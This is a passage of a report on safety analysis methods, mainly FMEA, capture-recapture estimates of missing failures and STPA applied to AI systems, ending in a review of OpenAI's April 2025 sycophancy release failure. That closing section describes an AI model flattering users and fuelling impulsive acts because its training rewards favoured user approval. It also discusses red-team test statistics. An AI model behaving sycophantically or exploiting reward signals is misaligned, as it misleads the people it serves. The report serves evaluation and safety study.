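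The scores are harder to defend. Occurrence makes sense for drivers who fill in hundreds of forms, because a team can count the mistakes, but much less sense for the choice of an algorithm, which the team makes once and which affects every truck if it is wrong. The medical device maker had a similar difficulty with an AI algorithm that traces borders in live video. The team gave "incorrect border identification" a severity of 10, an occurrence of 3 and a detection score of 3. But testing could reveal little until they had trained the algorithm, and the project was late because nobody could predict when it would be good enough. Perreault and Gallegos think this is a general problem, because companies want an FMEA early in a project, when much of the necessary information does not yet exist.

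Examining the process helps even less with failures of the whole system. Suppose the truck's model detects vehicles as accurately as its specification requires, but its distance estimates fluctuate slightly from moment to moment. The braking software might react to each fluctuation, and the truck behind might hit the braking truck. This could happen even if everyone who built the model did their job properly. A quality process therefore can't be relied on to produce a quality model, at least if "quality" includes safety.

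Torc and Khlaaf both treat FMEA as one part of a broader safety analysis. Khlaaf says that hardware techniques such as FMEA belong inside a framework that deals with the behaviour of the whole system. Schmitt and colleagues say that their method should be part of a larger safety case, and Step Zero, which was added later, puts the system-level analysis first. It is still disputed whether FMEA is worth doing inside that framework. It probably is for collecting and labelling data, where people repeat similar tasks thousands of times. For choosing an algorithm, a team would learn more from comparing the candidates directly than from a score.

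### What practitioners thought of it

Whether companies would do this work is a separate question. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people whose jobs at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and introduced STPA, a method for finding hazards in the instructions passed between people and machines. Each explanation took about five minutes and was followed by about ten minutes of discussion.

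The participants strongly agreed that both methods would give their work a structure it lacked. Several already did something like FMEA. When they tried to apply it to systems they knew, they easily thought of failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds unfavourably to people from poorer areas, but they doubted they could think of all of them. They also wanted to know whether to score an effect by its harm to the company or to the public. One research scientist said that a future risk might be 10% likely or 90% likely, with no way to tell which, so an occurrence score is little more than a guess.

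They disagreed about what to divide into parts. Some suggested the uses of a product, which for a food-tracking app might be logging meals and informing the user. Others suggested the stages of development, as Torc did three years later. One research scientist listed the stages as "dataset development, annotation, training, evaluation or deployment". Torc's specialists left out annotation, or labelling.

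Many also noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. They thought it would need a good understanding of who would use the system and where, and they were unsure how either method could work for a language model with no defined purpose.

The participants' biggest doubts were about their own companies. Product teams earn recognition for launching products, and a risk assessment can delay a launch. One product manager said FMEA and STPA were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new kind of person. STPA looked harder to introduce than FMEA because it was less familiar and needed more coordination between teams. Participants wanted evidence that it worked before they would try it. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 paper on safety engineering for machine learning, also lists the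 need for experienced specialists and the amount of labour as obstacles to hazard analysis.

These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they are better evidence about the companies than about the methods. FMEA is also easier to get wrong than it looks. Rismani and colleagues describe it as giving higher detection scores to failures that are more likely to be detected. If a team multiplied the scores that way, the failures with the best checks would rise to the top of the list. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*, a 2025 overview, uses the usual scale, which gives high scores to failures that are hard to detect.

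Companies that adopt FMEA can end up with a lot of pointless paperwork. The medical device team called one row, which covered on-screen image controls and scored 72, a "paperwork exercise". The company had reused the controls from earlier products, and everyone knew before filling in the row that no action would follow. Perreault and Gallegos propose analysing only those parts of a system that are new to the organisation, the first of their kind, or reused under changed conditions. This would save a lot of time, but someone has to decide what counts as a changed condition. The image controls are a borderline case, because the new product applied them to images of a different size.

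## How much a list leaves out: two hospital teams analyse the same process

A team that has finished an FMEA can't tell from its own list what is missing. A second team can give some idea of this if it analyses the same process without seeing the first team's work. Researchers in London tried this with two hospital teams, which studied how staff give antibiotics to patients. The experiment measured how much a list leaves out, which hardly anyone has done for machine learning.

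### Two lists of fifty

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, recruited two teams of seven from two teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust. Each team had at least one senior doctor, one pharmacist and one nurse. Both teams analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, intravenous antibiotics that can harm the kidneys or hearing. A doctor prescribes a dose, a nurse gives it, a laboratory measures the level in the blood, and a doctor decides whether to change the next dose.

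The two teams met separately, each for four 90-minute sessions. Each team listed 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists.

The paper gives the overlap as 17%, which is the 17 shared failures divided by the 100 entries on the two lists together. This understates the agreement, because each shared failure counts twice in the 100 and only once in the 17, so two identical lists would score 50%. The lists contain 83 distinct failures, and the teams shared about 20% of them. Each team found 34% of the failures on the other's list.

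The teams agreed even less about which failures mattered. *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Shebl, 2010), the doctoral thesis that describes the experiment in full, reports that none of the 17 shared failures had the same risk priority number on both lists. No failure appeared in both teams' top fives. If the trust had decided to tackle every failure that scored 168 or more, it would have had three to tackle from the first team's list and 34 from the second team's. One team thought that staff gave a dose at the wrong time once or twice a year, and the other thought it happened every three or four days.

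Some of the difference probably came from who was on each team. The first team included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. The second had four pharmacists and included two pharmacy reviews in its map of the process.

### What neither team listed

In the 2012 paper that also criticised the risk priority number, Shebl and colleagues compared both lists with incidents that staff in the trust had reported over three years. They found 52 reports about the two drugs, and 22 met their criteria. Thirteen of the 22 described a type of failure that at least one team had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions with the wrong route (the way a drug enters the body). The first team had listed giving the drug by the wrong route, but not prescribing it that way.

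Staff reported omitted doses more often than any other type of failure, but neither list included them. This is surprising, since the teams had thought of doses given at the wrong time, at the wrong rate and to the wrong patient. Torc's template includes prompt words such as "missing", which might have led the teams to consider omitted doses. They would have found them by reading the trust's own incident reports first.

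The 22 incidents are a small and uneven sample. Shebl and colleagues cite a comparison in which a hospital's reporting system picked up only about 6% of the adverse events that reviewers found in patients' records. A missed dose may leave an obvious gap on the drug chart, so staff may be more likely to report it than other failures. But the reports show that both teams left out something their colleagues already knew about.

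Asking experts to read the finished lists was less revealing. The researchers contacted 56 people who had not joined either team, and three senior doctors replied. One pointed out that the first team had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's age and weight. Another reported no omissions but questioned the scores. The third read the second team's list, called it "very comprehensive" and could not think of anything to add. Noticing a gap in a long, sensible list is probably harder than writing a new list.

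### Estimating the rest from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake using a method called capture-recapture, which also works on lists. Suppose they catch 50 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 50 and find that 17, or 34%, have marks. The 50 marked fish should then be about 34% of all the fish in the lake, which puts the total at 50 ÷ 0.34, or about 147.

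The first team's failures are like the marked fish, and the second team's list is like the second catch. If the lists have *a* and *b* entries and share *m* of them, the estimated total is:

*a* × *b* ÷ *m* = 50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

The two teams together listed 83 of an estimated 147 failures, or 56%, which leaves about 64 that neither team listed. On this estimate, each team alone found about a third of the failures.

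The incident reports provide a rough check on the estimate, which implies that 44% of failures were on neither list. Of the 22 incidents, 9 (41%) were of types on neither list. The match is mostly luck, because those nine incidents involved only two types of failure. The teams were also probably better at listing failures that staff often report than rare ones.

### What could make the estimate wrong

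The method assumes that the teams worked independently. They did not talk to each other, but they had the same two facilitators, the same briefing and the same hospital guidelines, and the researchers gave both teams the first and last steps of the process. People with the same preparation tend to think of the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Obvious failures have a similar effect. Almost any team would list "wrong dose", while every team may miss an obscure failure. If 10 of the 17 shared failures were so obvious that any team would have listed them, each team had 40 less obvious failures, seven of them shared, and the estimate becomes 10 + (40 × 40 ÷ 7), or about 239.

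Differences in expertise have the opposite effect. If a laboratory manager looks mainly for laboratory failures and pharmacists mainly for pharmacy failures, the lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. The counts alone can't show which effect was stronger, but neither list included omitted doses, which suggests that the teams shared at least one blind spot.

The estimate also depends on when two entries count as the same failure. Stricter matching finds fewer shared failures and so raises the estimate. The matching in Shebl's thesis took considerable judgement. Shebl matched the second team's three entries about doctors failing to write a prescription to a single entry on the first team's list, and matched two of the first team's entries, wrong rate and wrong route, to one entry on the second team's list. Two other matches are doubtful. One pairs not checking the results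 of a bacterial culture with not sending a sample for culture, and the other pairs not finding a doctor to write a prescription with a doctor not writing it. The thesis's table of shared failures also leaves out inaccurate blood-level results, although the thesis elsewhere gives both teams' scores for that failure.

| Way of counting | Entries on each list | Shared | Estimated total | On neither list |
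|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 50 and 50 | 17 | 147 | 64 |
| Merging entries that match the same failure | 49 and 48 | 17 | 138 | 58 |
| Rejecting the two doubtful matches | 50 and 50 | 15 | 167 | 82 |
| Adding inaccurate blood-level results | 50 and 50 | 18 | 139 | 57 |

Chance affects the estimate more than any of these choices. Even if every assumption held, the usual formula for sampling error would give a range of roughly 100 to 185 for the total. The teams probably missed dozens of failures, but 64 is too precise a figure.

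### Why no estimate can prove a list complete

If the two lists had been identical, the formula would have given 50 × 50 ÷ 50 = 50, implying that nothing was missing. But two teams that overlook the same failures could produce identical lists, neither of which includes omitted doses. Capture-recapture can only estimate the failures that teams like these had some chance of listing, so failures that nobody on either team could have thought of don't change the estimate, however many there are.

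Records of real use have a similar limit, because a failure that happens once in a million doses will probably not appear in three years of reports from two hospitals. Statisticians can estimate how much a sample leaves out by counting the kinds that appear in it only once. Under the Good-Turing method, if *n* observations include *f* kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about *f* ÷ *n*. Suppose the appliance shop sorts 200 complaints about its chatbot by cause, and 30 causes appear only once. The chance that the next complaint has a new cause is about 15%, but the shop still doesn't know what that cause will be or how much harm it will do.

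Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) adapt this idea to machine learning in *Blind-Spot Mass*. They estimate how much of a system's use falls into situations with fewer than five examples in the data. The share was about 95% both for people wearing motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

These figures depend heavily on how finely one divides the situations. In one set of sensor data, sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The 95% figure comes from an even finer division. Pal and colleagues also used the observed frequencies as their probabilities, so a situation that never appeared in the data has a probability of zero. A model may also do well in situations it has rarely seen. The result is a good reason to doubt that a test set covers everything, but it does not estimate how often a system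 will fail.

Even a complete list would go out of date. While Shebl was still collecting data, changes in the hospital laboratory removed some of the failures the teams had listed. For example, doctors were moving from paper request forms to electronic ones. The electronic form required them to say whether a blood sample came before or after a dose, while 10 of 45 paper forms lacked the necessary information. An electronic system can also fail in ways that paper can't. Shebl and colleagues call the conclusions of an FMEA "short lived" because of such changes and because junior doctors keep moving between hospitals.

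New uses bring new failures even if nobody changes the system, and because no one can foresee every use, no list of failures can be complete. The two teams left out intensive care, where staff gave vancomycin as a continuous infusion instead of in separate doses. Of the 52 incident reports the researchers first found, 14 were about continuous infusions, twice as many as about omitted doses. If another ward began to use infusions, the teams' lists would not cover it. The same would happen if the appliance shop let its chatbot change delivery addresses.

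### What a test without failures can show

Testing can also miss failures, but it lets us estimate an upper limit on how often they occur. If a system fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So if a system passes all *n* tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

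Suppose the appliance shop tests its chatbot on 300 refund requests and finds no wrong refunds. The true rate of wrong refunds could still be as high as 1%. With 5,000 refund requests a month, that would be up to 50 wrong refunds.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety tests of AI models. AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts that try to get a model to produce harmful output. A model that passes all of them could still fail on up to 0.57% of prompts, or about one in 174. A model that failed once in a thousand prompts would have a 59% chance of passing the test. A clean result is still good evidence against common failures, since a model that failed once in a hundred prompts would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time.

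These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. In an example Kaur gives, prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group are slightly correlated, which reduces the effective number of prompts to about 29% of the actual number. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150 independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 0.57% to about 2%.

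The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. A thousand correct QRISK2 scores from hand-typed details would have put the failure rate for such inputs below 0.3%, but would have set no limit for scores calculated from the patient record, where the fault was. More tests with hand-typed details would have lowered the limit without exposing the fault.

### Similar experiments on machine learning systems

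Few researchers seem to have repeated the hospital experiment on a machine learning system. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, would suit it well, since two teams could attack the same model and compare their findings. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has not agreed on the scope, structure or assessment criteria for red teaming, which would make two teams' findings hard to match. *STAR* (2024) warns that red teamers tend to choose familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, so extra attacks may find the same ones again. If both teams did this, a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of weaknesses would be too low.

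The nearest equivalents come from experiments in which researchers plant errors and see which ones AI reviewers find. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested several AI reviewers on astrophysics papers with planted errors. The reviewers had similar success rates but found noticeably different errors. The correlation between any two of them ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, where 1 would mean that they found exactly the same errors.

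*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the opposite result. Models from several companies looked for five planted defects in a short specification for a system of AI agents and found mostly the same ones. The models had little room to differ, because there were only five defects and most were easy to find. A smaller model missed one of the harder defects in every run.

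When researchers plant errors, they know the true total, so they can measure coverage directly instead of estimating it. But they can only plant errors that somebody has already thought of. These experiments can therefore show which of those errors a reviewer overlooks, but not which errors everyone has failed to imagine.

Using a second language model in place of a second team would cost much less, but the models may be far from independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families carried only about as much information as two independent ones. If two models miss the same failures because their makers trained them in similar ways, their lists will agree closely and the estimate of what is missing will be much too small.

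### Why an incomplete list can still be useful

The hospital staff thought the exercise had been worthwhile. According to Shebl, all of them said it had let them examine the process thoroughly with colleagues from other professions. Both teams also mapped the main steps correctly, identifying the same ones Shebl had recorded while following pharmacists around the wards and talking to staff.

*Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) recommends keeping the mapping but no longer relying on the scores to set priorities. That seems right given these results. A nurse who learns that the laboratory analyses samples in batches has learned something useful, even if the list is incomplete.

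The main objection to FMEA is the time it takes. In the hospital studies that Dean Franklin and colleagues reviewed, an FMEA took an average of about 96 hours of staff time, much of it spent on scoring. In a more recent six-month trial, reported in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff caring for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics and completed eight. They dropped seven because participants had no time.

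Few organisations will therefore pay for a second full team. They could more cheaply ask two or three people to write their own lists before the first meeting, then count how many entries they share. A small overlap would strongly suggest that much is missing, but a large one would not show that the list was nearly complete. The team could then compare the combined list with incident reports and audits, as Shebl and colleagues suggest.

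Listing a failure also doesn't prevent it unless somebody acts on the list. After the teams had finished, Shebl followed 109 patients' blood tests for 26 days. One patient had three very high vancomycin results, which the laboratory phoned through to the ward. The patient kept receiving the drug for five days, until doctors diagnosed kidney failure and stopped it. Both teams had listed the failure to interpret such results, but the study did not include carrying out their recommendations.

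## Analysing control and feedback: STPA on three AI systems

The ward that kept giving vancomycin had the laboratory's results, but the prescription stayed the same. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding problems of this kind. An analyst maps who gives instructions to whom, asks how each instruction could be unsafe, and checks what information the person or program giving it would need.

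Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. She treats safety as a property of the whole system, because harm can arise even when every part works as specified. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) mentions an automatic insulin pump whose glucose sensor takes readings more or less often than expected. The sensor and the dosing software could each pass their own tests, and the patient could still get a dose based on an old reading.

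Leveson would call this inadequate control. A controller is anyone or anything that constrains what something else does, such as a doctor, a program or a management team. Leveson adopted four conditions for control from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what it controls, and a good enough picture of how that thing works. In the insulin example, the software meets every condition except observation.

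### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. Analysts begin by listing losses, which can involve anything stakeholders value, and the hazards that could lead to them. They also draw a boundary around the part of the system that its designers can control. For example, Rismani and colleagues explain that a roofing company can put fences on the roof it is repairing but not on the house next door.

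Next they draw a control diagram, with each controller above whatever it controls. Arrows pointing down are instructions, called control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.

In the third step, the analysts ask what happens if the controller doesn't give a control action, gives it wrongly, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. They do this for every control action, and any of these cases that would lead to a hazard in some situation is an "unsafe control action".

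The last step is to work out why someone or something would act that way. A doctor may misunderstand an alarm, a sensor may send a wrong reading, or an instruction may never arrive. Each explanation is a loss scenario, which the analysts try to rule out with a safety requirement.

In an FMEA, every entry starts with something failing. An STPA entry can describe an instruction that was perfectly correct an hour earlier.

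### A warning system for preterm infants

Late-onset sepsis is a severe infection that begins after a baby's first week of life, and preterm infants are especially prone to it. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests tend to detect it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, and these have side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning model, to predict sepsis before doctors suspect it. At the time of the analysis, the model was running in "shadow mode", meaning it made predictions but doctors did not use them.

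Rismani and colleagues analysed the project in three parts: preparing the data, building the model and using it on the ward. For the ward, the losses they list include an infant's life or health, staff time and the doctor's reputation. They also list three hazards: the doctor misunderstands the model's output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late.

The control diagram has two versions, which show the same software under different hospital policies. In the first, doctors may ignore the warning system, so the doctor is at the top. One arrow runs down to the laboratory ("order a blood culture") and another to the infant ("diagnose and prescribe"). The system's alarms are only feedback to the doctor. In the second, the hospital requires doctors to use the system, so the system is above the doctor and its alarm is a control action.

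The table applies the four questions to the alarm in the second diagram. The first three answers are based on the study, and the fourth is an illustrative example.

| Question | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The system raises no alarm although the infant's risk is high | Late diagnosis |
| Wrongly given | It raises an alarm for an infant who has no sepsis | Needless antibiotics |
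| Mistimed | It raises the alarm too late for early treatment | Late diagnosis |
| Wrong duration | The alarm stops before a doctor has seen it | Late diagnosis |

The study has an entry for excessive alerts instead of one for duration. This is a realistic worry, since doctors who hear constant false alarms start to ignore them, but it concerns how often the system gives alarms, which none of the four questions covers directly.

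For the first row, one of the study's explanations for a late diagnosis is that a doctor who hears no alarm assumes the risk is low. For example, an infant's readings might stop reaching the model at two in the morning. Without readings, the model can't calculate a score, so the software raises no alarm. The doctor on duty can't distinguish this from a healthy infant, and doesn't order a blood culture until eight, when the infant is visibly ill. The model and the alarm both meet their specifications, because nobody specified what should happen when there is no score.

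Rismani and colleagues leave safety requirements out of their guideline and give none for this system. A suitable requirement would be that the display must show when the model last scored each infant and alert staff if the model has produced no score for 30 minutes. Staff could test this by unplugging the data feed. An FMEA team might also have listed a broken data feed, but could easily have recorded the effect as "no prediction" and given it a low severity rating. The danger is clearer once someone asks how the doctor will interpret the missing prediction.

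The analysis of the training data identified a more specific hazard, that the data may include features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. If doctors order a certain test mainly when they are worried, a model could learn to treat the order as a sign of sepsis. It would do well on past records but be of little use on the ward, where it is supposed to give a warning before anyone is worried. Other entries are much vaguer, such as "The system creates a model/output that does not meet performance requirements", which is hardly more helpful than "lack of capability or robustness" was to the appliance shop.

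STPA's four questions resemble the guide words of an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), developed for chemical plants. A HAZOP team takes each quantity in a design, such as the flow through a pipe, and combines it with words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". "No flow" might make them think of a blocked valve, and "reverse flow" of a tank filling with the wrong chemical. For the infants' risk scores, "other than" might suggest a score that belongs to the baby in the next cot. In STPA, that would count as an alarm wrongly given, but the question points to the mistake less directly.

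### What changes when the system uses AI

The study's other two systems are very different from the warning model. One is an algorithm that uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to set insulin doses without a human in the loop. The other is a text-to-image model that a filmmaker uses for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that the basic steps of STPA worked for all three systems, but they had to interpret some steps differently. They turned their changes into a guideline called PHASE.

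The first change was to the losses. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but the list for the image model includes creativity and diversity, and people disagree about what counts as losing those. The analysts also drew their boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, instead of the model itself. Developers choose the data and the settings, but have no direct control over what the model learns from them.

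A third change let the same component be a controller in one diagram and a controlled process in another, as the warning system was. The most useful addition is probably a new type of loss scenario, in which an update, retraining or wider use changes what a system can do and the safeguards don't keep up. Analysts of conventional equipment can usually assume that its abilities stay fixed.

Rismani and colleagues say their version of the method lets analysts find hazards that arise from the whole system, include social causes such as deadlines, trace each harm to someone who could prevent it, and revise the analysis as the system changes.

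The image model illustrates the second and third benefits. Many public image generators have one filter that screens prompts and another that screens finished pictures. In several of the study's scenarios, the company's responsible AI team has too many reviews to do and delivers new filter settings late. The product team launches with the old settings, which somebody may have chosen for a different product. The generator then blocks harmless prompts or lets harmful pictures through. A published risk list would probably contain only the entry "toxic content". These scenarios include the two teams and the missed deadline, so a manager can see what to change.

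The study does not demonstrate the fourth benefit, because it includes no example of analysts revising a diagram after one of these systems changed.

The testing was thin. Rismani carried out the analyses, working with two reinforcement learning researchers on the insulin system, and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The co-authors commented on drafts. Four graduate students tested an early version of the guideline, and the researchers refined it using feedback from workshops and tutorials. The infant and insulin systems were not yet treating patients, so there were no incident reports to compare with the lists, as there had been for the hospital teams and their antibiotics. The study therefore shows that a trained analyst can apply STPA to AI and get plausible results, but not what share of the real failure modes the analyst found or whether a different analyst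 would have found the same ones.

The published lists also contain small mistakes. One hazard in the infant analysis is missing the word "not", so it describes a dataset that does comply with privacy regulations. A developer working from the list would have noticed this quickly.

### Google's quota software

The best evidence from a software company that STPA works comes from Google, which first used the method in 2020. Google says it analyses "pure software systems", and its best-documented example is ordinary automation rather than a machine learning model.

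Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe that example in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024). SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Google gives some of its internal software a quota of computing resources. If a service regularly uses less than its quota, a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota. The reduction is unsafe if it leaves the service with less than it needs.

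In 2021, the rightsizer received incorrect usage figures for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a much smaller quota from them. The software waited several weeks before applying the reduction so that somebody could step in if the new quota was wrong, but it sent no alert that a reduction was pending. It then cut the quota, which caused a significant outage.

The rightsizer and the delay both worked as designed, but the usage figures were wrong, so this was partly an ordinary fault. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusts quotas but understood the feedback to it less well. They have since noticed the same imbalance in many other systems. QRISK2 also fits this pattern, because the formula was right and the fault was in the software that supplied its inputs. An analyst who asked how a doctor's information about a patient's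 risk could be wrong would have had a good chance of reaching the code mapping.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not make clear whether anyone analysed the rightsizer before the outage. If the analysis came afterwards, the example shows that STPA can explain an incident, which is easier than predicting one.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 account of Google's first pilot by Falzone and John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the handbook. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

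This is an impressive result for two part-time engineers, but it is Google's own estimate of what would have happened. Engineers who already know about an outage will find it easier to recognise its cause in a diagram. It is also unclear what the same two people would have found by reading code and old post-mortems for five months. Google's later claims are larger and less precise. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report "hundreds of scenarios" found before they led to an outage. Klein, in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, says that a Google Maps team prevented major incidents by using STPA during design, but the summary of the talk gives no figures.

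The results may not carry over to a hospital ward. An engineer can read the rule that reduces a quota and work out what it will do with a wrong number, but nobody can work out in the same way when a tired doctor will ignore an alarm.

### Help from language models

Answering four questions about every arrow in a large diagram is tedious, and a language model seems well suited to the work. Mylius argues that STPA makes using one more practical because it divides the analysis into small, clearly defined tasks and records how each entry follows from the previous ones. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, which lists labour as an obstacle to hazard analysis, also proposes that language models do part of an STPA while people check the critical steps. It is a position paper with a worked example and doesn't measure how well the models perform.

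Mylius cites Graydon and Lehman (2025), who examined proposals to have language models help write safety arguments, a closely related task. They concluded that people should treat such uses as experimental until research shows they are valid. Mylius accepts this but thinks newer reasoning models could soon become much more reliable.

STPA's structure makes it easy to hand over but also encourages padding. A language model that has to fill every cell may invent a danger when one of the four questions doesn't apply. In one example from PHASE, a judge enters a defendant's details into COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and two of the four answers are "Not applicable".

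A model may also list the same danger several times in different words, since a missing alarm and a very late one have much the same effect on an infant. People do this too, and the hazards for COMPAS include a judge who misuses the prediction and, on the next line, a judge who misuses the system. But a person writing 30 entries soon gets bored of repeating them, while a model can produce 3,000. Someone who knows the ward then has to read them all, which could easily take longer than writing a shorter list.

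A reviewer can cross out a false entry, but if the model leaves out a nurse because nobody put one in the diagram, there is no entry for the reviewer to question.

### What the analysis costs

Estimates of the time needed vary widely. For the image model, the lead analyst spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the three parts. The eight interviews and 15-person workshop that came first probably took much longer. *STPA for program management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, which comes to about 50 hours between them. For some of Google's most complex systems, Falzone and Treynor Sloss estimate "engineer-weeks" per analysis.

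A hospital or a large company can manage these amounts, and the second analysis should take less work because much of the diagram can stay the same. Mylius suggests that an AI company start with one or two people and a single threat, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. According to the summary of Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google has been adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical for commercial software.

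A more serious limitation is that the analysis covers only what is in the diagram, so an incomplete diagram produces an incomplete list of failures. Slides from a USENIX (2025) conference, where a Google engineer taught the method, describe its output as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". The list can be comprehensive only in covering the diagram. If a diagram has ten control actions, there are 40 questions, and a reviewer can check that somebody has answered each of them. FMEA has no equivalent check.

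In the infant analysis, Rismani and colleagues left nurses and parents out of the ward diagram to keep it simple, although they expected both to be involved. A nurse may well be the first person to hear an alarm and decide whether to wake a doctor. Without a nurse, the diagram has no arrow for "call the doctor", so nobody asks what happens if the call comes too late. PHASE advises starting with three or four controllers and four or five control actions, then adding detail. This is sensible, provided the team does add the detail later. According to the study's supplement, results can also be "drastically different" depending on which part of a system the analysts choose.

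The lists also get long. The three parts of the infant analysis produced 33 unsafe control actions, and the three parts of the image model analysis produced 47. PHASE says it is relatively easy to find two to five loss scenarios for each, which would give the hospital between 66 and 165 scenarios. STPA avoids the faulty arithmetic of the risk priority number by leaving it out, but it has no built-in way to rank the items, so the hospital still has to decide what to fix first.

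Mylius answers that every entry can be traced to a hazard and a loss, so a team can pick the loss it cares about most and follow only the entries that lead to it. This works if different hazards lead to different losses. On the infant ward, all three hazards can lead to an infant's death or injury, and in the insulin analysis every hazard is linked to every loss. A team focused on saving lives would therefore have to keep every entry.

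## Internal review before release: failures missed at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can run only so many checks before a launch, however long its list of hazards, and it must decide which checks can stop the launch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both published post-mortems on releases that went wrong, explaining what failed, why, and why nobody caught it sooner. OpenAI's covers an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Anthropic's cover three server faults in August and September 2025 and three changes to a coding tool in March and April 2026.

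### OpenAI's review stages

In April 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an updated version went through before release.

| Check | What staff looked at | Role in the launch decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | A guide to how useful the model would be |
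| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who spent a lot of time talking to it | A judgement to weigh against the scores |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm that a malicious user could do, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
| Evaluations of hallucination and deception | Invented facts and misleading answers | Mostly tracked progress |
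| Frontier risk tests and red teaming | Help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and attempts to make the model misbehave | Part of the safety review, but only for some launches |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of real users | A guide to what users liked |

In an A/B test, a company gives some users the new version and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI ran this test last, once a model had passed the safety checks.

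The tests that could block a release mostly covered deliberate misuse, so a model that harmed well-meaning users by agreeing with them too readily could pass them all.

### How good changes combined into a bad one

Sycophancy is a tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good judgement. OpenAI says the April update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

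The cause lay in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

OpenAI's engineers combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, because each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

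Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points towards the flattering answer. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6 points, so an engineer who tested each change separately would find an honest model every time. With two changes, the honest answer leads by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to push the model towards flattery.

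Other accounts put more of the blame on the thumbs-up data. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning will always exploit the easiest of several rewards, and that OpenAI made its training more complicated faster than it extended its tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

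The combination explains why the model became sycophantic, but not why the review missed the sycophancy. OpenAI evaluated the combined model, so a single test for sycophancy could have caught the problem even if nobody had foreseen the interaction.

### The testers who thought something was off

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release review. A test was feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

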